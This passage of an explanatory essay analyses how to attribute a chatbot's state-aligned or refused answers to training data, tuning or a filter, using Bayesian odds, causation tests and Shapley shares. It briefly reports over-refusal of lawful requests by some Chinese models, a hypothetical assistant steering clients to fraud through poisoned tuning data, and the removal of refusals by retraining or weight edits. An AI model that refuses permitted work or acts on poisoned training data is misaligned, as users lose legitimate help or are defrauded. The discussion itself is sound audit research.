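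The search also can't cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, because OLMo 3's data leaned the same way at both stages. The base model already had the same general pattern of opinions as the later versions, so pretraining was probably enough to produce the direction of those opinions. Tuning may have strengthened them or only made the model better at answering the questions. Pythia, a base model with no tuned version, gave so many invalid answers that its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant.

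Finding no match in a sample can also mislead. The largest sample contained about 474,000 documents, which is enough to estimate the share of political text but not to rule out rare subjects. If one document in a million describes a particular protest, a sample of this size has a 62% chance of containing none. A corpus of a billion documents would still include about a thousand that describe the protest, and the model could have learned from those.

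Researchers could test whether matching text caused an answer by retraining the model without that text. This test can still fail if other documents express the same view in different words, because the model could learn the answer from those instead.

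## How much evidence a confident attribution needs

Each of these comparisons leaves some doubt, so a confident attribution usually has to combine several of them. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. In its odds form, it weighs one explanation against another:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of tuning over training data start as how many times more probable tuning seemed before any test. Evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if tuning produced the answer, divided by its probability if the data did. A ratio of 10 raises the odds of tuning tenfold, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 favours the data.

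### One answer and three pieces of evidence

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Taiwan in the set phrases of Chinese state media, and exactly one part of the system is responsible, either the data, the tuning or a filter that pastes in an approved text. The table starts with all three equally likely and adds evidence one piece at a time. All figures are illustrative.

| | Data | Tuning | Filter |
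|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of official phrasing | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability after this evidence | 35.3% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Chance that the answer survives in a local copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Probability after this evidence | 45.9% | 53.5% | 0.6% |
| Chance that the base model doesn't give the answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability after this evidence | 9.6% | 89.4% | 1.1% |

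Each step multiplies an origin's probability by the chance of the new evidence under that origin, then divides by the total for all three origins. After the official phrasing, tuning has a probability of 0.7 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.4), or 41%. A reader would notice the phrasing first, but tuning is still more likely to be the wrong explanation than the right one.

The test on a local copy nearly rules out the filter, which doesn't run on the user's machine. The 0.02 allows for mistakes in the test. The probability of tuning rises to 53.5%, but only because tuning and data share the probability that the filter loses. The odds between tuning and data stay at 7 to 6, since either would leave the answer in the weights.

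Only the base model's output helps distinguish tuning from training data. If the model had learned the answer from its training data, the base model would probably give it too. The base model is therefore eight times as likely not to give the answer if tuning produced it, so the odds in favor of tuning rise from 7:6 to about 9:1.

The result depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who started with 80% for the data and 10% each for tuning and a filter, perhaps because the developer was American and had no business in China, would end with a probability of only a little over 50% for tuning. The result also depends on the quality of the tests. If an awkward prompt made the base-model test miss a data-driven answer 40% of the time instead of 10%, the probability of tuning would be 69% instead of 89%.

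Moving from even odds to 95% confidence requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 19. Official phrasing, a surface cue, has a ratio of about 1.17 between tuning and data, so it would take 20 independent cues of that strength. The base-model test has a ratio of 8, so only one more test with a ratio of about 2.4 would be needed.

Measuring a likelihood ratio requires cases where the origin is known. One could count how often the same slogans appear in answers from the Llama model that Waight's team trained on state news, and in answers from the small Qwen model that *R1dacted* tuned on official answers about Taiwan. The ratio would be better than a guess, but still rough, because the two models differ in other ways.

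### Slogans, tone and script from one cause

An answer full of state-media slogans will usually also have an official tone and, if it is in Chinese, simplified characters. Because these cues tend to occur together, counting them as three separate pieces of evidence overstates the case for tuning. If each had the chances that the table gives for official phrasing, multiplying them would raise the probability of tuning from 41% to 55%, slightly more than it was after the local copy, even though nobody has run a test. Ten such cues would raise it to 82%.

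This is a mistake because the cues come as a set. A passage copied from the People's Daily brings its slogans, tone and characters with it, whether the model learned it in pretraining, the developer used it as a tuning example or a filter pasted it in. The correct calculation uses the chance of each cue given the ones already counted:

P(slogans, tone, script | tuning) = P(slogans | tuning) × P(tone | slogans, tuning) × P(script | slogans, tone, tuning)

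If slogans come with an official tone 95% of the time, whether data, tuning or a filter produced the answer, the tone adds no evidence once the reader has counted the slogans. Its likelihood ratio is then 1. The script adds none either, for the same reason, so the probability of tuning stays at 41%. A code in the network traffic that indicates a filter does add evidence, because copying a newspaper's style wouldn't produce it.

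Tests can also depend on each other. If someone downloads a distilled model by mistake and takes it for R1, that error undermines both the local test and the comparison with R1's base model. Repeating a question a hundred times gives a better estimate of how often the model refuses, but it doesn't provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence about why. The six linked studies of state media are stronger together because they used different methods, which are less likely to fail for the same reason.

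### When any one origin is enough

In the calculation so far, we assumed a single origin, which is often unrealistic for a company with several safeguards. Suppose instead that a slanted corpus, the tuning and the filter are each enough on their own to produce the official answer. The table lists all eight combinations of these causes being present or absent.

| Slanted data | Tuning | Filter | Official answer? | Single removal that would stop it |
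|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Data |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Tuning |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Filter |
| No | No | No | No | – |

A researcher could start with the full service, shown in the top row, and change one part at a time, restoring each before changing the next. The answer would stay the same whether the researcher switched off the filter, undid the tuning or retrained the model on a different corpus. The researcher might conclude that none of the three mattered, although each can produce the answer alone.

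This also changes what the earlier probabilities mean. The 0.6% for the filter was the probability that it was the *only* origin. If more than one part can be enough to produce the answer by itself, there are seven possibilities, one for each row with an official answer. If all seven start equally likely, the probability that the filter is among the sufficient parts is four in seven, or 57%. After the answer survives in a local copy, with the same chances as before, this falls only to 50%, so the local test is only weak evidence against a filter that could also produce the answer by itself.

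### The limits of "but for"

Courts have long dealt with this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If two fires join and burn down a house, and either would have destroyed it alone, neither passes this test. Courts regard that result as absurd and hold anyone who culpably started one of the fires liable. But according to the encyclopedia's entry on counterfactual theories, Lewis thought such cases didn't produce clear enough judgements to test a theory of causation.

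One alternative, the NESS test, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. In the example above, tuning is sufficient by itself given the ordinary operation of the service, so it is a cause, and so are the data and the filter. The test avoids the absurd result, but a company can't use it to decide which part to change.

If two people start separate fires and one fire burns down a house before the other reaches it, courts hold the person who started the fire that destroyed it liable, and not the other person. By that reasoning, an input filter that blocks a question causes the refusal, even if the model behind it would also have refused.

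Another approach is to ask what caused the harm in its exact form. Without DeepSeek's filter, a user might get a refusal about being "helpful and harmless" instead of one about "my current scope". The filter then passes the but-for test for the wording, though not for the refusal. But if the outcome is specified in enough detail, almost everything becomes a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach, which would make the victim's dinner a cause of death. Similarly, removing a few recipes from a language model's training corpus might change a comma in its answer about Taiwan. An attribution should therefore state what counts as the same answer, such as an exact sentence or any refusal.

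A confident attribution should also state what replaces the part imagined to be missing. *Causation in the Law* describes a defendant who destroyed a life preserver on a boat before a sailor drowned. Whether the sailor would have drowned without that act depends on whether we imagine the preserver in its place or destroyed anyway by heavy seas. Likewise, "without the tuning" could mean a base model that hardly answers questions or the same base with neutral tuning. The comparison between R1 and V3 shows only what happened with R1's tuning in place of V3's.

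### What equal shares of one third mean

If all three origins are causes, responsibility can be divided between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. When any one cause is enough to produce the answer, the first one added gets all the credit because the other two add nothing. Each cause comes first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of one third.

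The mathematical case for this method is good. Young proved in 1985 that it is the only method in which the shares add up to the whole, parts with the same role get the same share, and a part's share never falls when its contributions rise. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) cites this proof and uses the method to divide blame among members of a group.

But a share of one third doesn't mean that a part produced a third of the answer, that it has a one-in-three chance of being the origin, or that removing it would make the answer a third less common. In this example, removing it changes nothing. *MinShap* (2026) makes the same point about statistical models, where a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds no information once the others are present.

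Equal shares also don't show how the parts work together. The table compares three systems that each have all three parts. Its last column gives the degree of responsibility, a measure by Chockler and Halpern that *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes. For a given part, this degree is 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other parts one must change before changing that part alters the result.

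| What produces the answer | Remove one part | Shapley share of each part | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one part | Answer remains | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Any two parts | Answer remains | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All three parts together | Answer disappears | 1/3 | 1 |

To stop the answer, a company would have to remove all three parts in the top row, two in the middle row and one in the bottom row. The Shapley shares are the same in all three rows. The degree of responsibility differs, but according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, the specific value of such a measure may have no meaning beyond ranking the causes.

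The shares also depend on how the parts are counted. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding a duplicate variable changes the shares of the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose an auditor lists supervised tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and each is enough to produce the official answer. Each of the four parts now gets a quarter, so tuning's total rises from a third to a half and the shares of the data and the filter fall, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

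Kumar and colleagues also discuss a proposal to average only over orders that put causes before their effects. An auditor who similarly used only the order in which a company builds its service would put the data first and give it all the credit. Shares of responsibility are therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also publishes the list of parts, the permitted orders and the results for each combination.

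### Testing the parts in combination

Switching off components of a model can make their role look smaller than it is, because other components may compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by studying how a small language model, GPT-2 small, completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, components that pass information between words, contribute heavily to producing "Mary". With all three working, the model scored the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Switching them off changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Switching off the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

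To find such backups, the researchers measured how much each head mattered before and after they removed the main ones, then ranked the heads by the increase. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researchers also proved that measurements of individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

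The same procedure would work on a chat service. A company could turn off its filter and test two models, the usual tuned one and a version retuned not to refuse. If only the retuned model gives the user a full answer, the filter and the tuning were each enough to prevent one.

Mueller recommends adding components as well as removing them, which matters even when no component produces the answer every time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the data alone would produce the official answer 60% of the time, the tuning 90% and the filter 95%, each independently of the others. Together they produce it 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05). Without the tuning, the rate is still 98%, and a researcher could easily dismiss the two or so exceptions in a hundred attempts as chance. Adding the same tuning to a system without the other two components would raise the rate from 0% to 90%, which is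 hard to miss.

Complete removal may also be too crude a test. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a deletion gives only one data point, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. A developer could instead train versions of the model with 10%, 50% and 100% of the refusal examples and see whether the filter blocks more answers as the model refuses less.

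Outsiders can observe only some of the eight combinations of data, tuning and filter. The official app shows the full system, a local copy leaves out the filter, and the base model with neutral tuning leaves only the data. When the filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, outsiders also see the filter acting alone. If the same version also refuses the question when run locally, the filter and the weights are each enough to cause a refusal. Seeing what happens without the slanted data requires pretraining again.

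Developers may be able to avoid some of this retraining. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses records of a training run to estimate what the model would have done without a particular training stage, and checks the estimates by retraining models without that stage. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.86 to 0.98 for a classifier of toxic comments. For a classifier of face photographs, it was only 0.55 for the earliest stage and 0.84 for the last. On chest X-rays, the last stage was the hardest to estimate, but the paper's mathematical error bound grows with the amount of training that follows a stage, so it is looser for early stages such as pretraining.

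It is not yet known whether the method works on large models. It also checks the effect of removing only one stage at a time, so if two stages were each enough to produce the answer, it would miss both unless someone also checked the effect of removing them together.

### What each level of access can support

Investigators can attribute the same answer with different levels of confidence, depending on what they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and tuning data, and attributes the behaviour to poisoned tuning examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and prompts, and can explain what happened in its own system with medium confidence. A regulator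 with only the outputs can show that the behaviour was systematic, but can't tell whether it came from the model or its inputs.

The paper describes its procedure as a first scaffold that nobody has yet tested on real investigations. More access doesn't guarantee a better conclusion, since a provider might fail to make the right comparison. The table gives the strongest claim that each level of access would normally support.

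| Access | Strongest claim | What would overturn it | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | How often the service gives the answer, or that a filter acted if text vanishes | An update to the service, or a display fault | "On 5 March, the service refused this question in all five attempts. The cause is unknown." |
| API | A filter blocked the request, if the server returns a specific code | The server uses the same code for other errors | "The server's code indicates that a filter blocked this question. The model might also have refused it." |
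| Open weights | The weights are enough to produce the answer without the company's filter | The download is a different version, or the software adds a system prompt | "The released model refuses without the company's filter. It could have learned to do so at any stage of training." |
| Base and chat models | Tuning made the answer much more likely | The base model isn't the chat model's parent, or the prompt hid the answer | "Tuning probably explains most of these refusals, because the base model rarely avoids the same questions." |
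| Training data with retraining | Particular text or examples change the answer by a measured amount, alone or in combination | The result doesn't hold in repeated runs or at the original model's size | "In this model, the state news and the tuning examples were each enough. Removing both stopped the official answer." |

Each of these claims applies to one version of a model on one date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links an answer to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without such a record, an outsider may not know if the company updated its model between the original answer and the test.

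Even retraining has to match the original process closely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding a fairly small amount of text meant to improve a model's behaviour near the end of pretraining could work about as well as spreading ten times as much throughout. This is another reason for caution about the Llama experiment, in which the state media came last in training.

### What outsiders can still say

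Outsiders rarely get the access listed in the lower rows. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and models, though some companies release weights. Even developers of open models seldom publish a version from every stage of training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo, which has four such versions, as an exception. For closed models, Lin calls the boundary between the weights and external filters "empirically opaque".

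Official audits don't yet solve this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products. When companies share more, they can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for safety and security audits, but say the top two aren't yet feasible.

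Many useful claims about a slanted answer don't need a full attribution. Liu and colleagues' finding that four Chinese models refused more lawful requests set in China is enough for a user choosing a chatbot, and for a regulator deciding whether to ask the company for records. If critics had to prove a slanted answer's origin first, companies could avoid criticism by keeping their systems closed.

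Ruling out one explanation can be just as useful. A business that plans to build on an open model can test a local copy to see whether the refusals remain without the filter, and it doesn't need to work out whether the data or the tuning caused them. It would need the base-model comparison only to choose a remedy, and it could also just try one. According to Lin, independent groups have already reduced R1's political refusals by training it further on factual answers and by editing its weights directly. Those results show that the refusals were removable, but not which stage of training produced them.

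Companies could also allow better tests without releasing their weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs gives more accurate estimates than sampling its answers. With those probabilities, an outsider could measure how likely the model was to continue with an official slogan, even one that almost never appeared in a sample. A company could also run an outsider's questions with the filter on and off and publish both sets of answers, which would show the filter's effect.

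Legal responsibility for a wrong answer may not depend on what produced it either. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The customer had to show what the chatbot had told him, but not whether its training data, tuning or instructions had caused the mistake.
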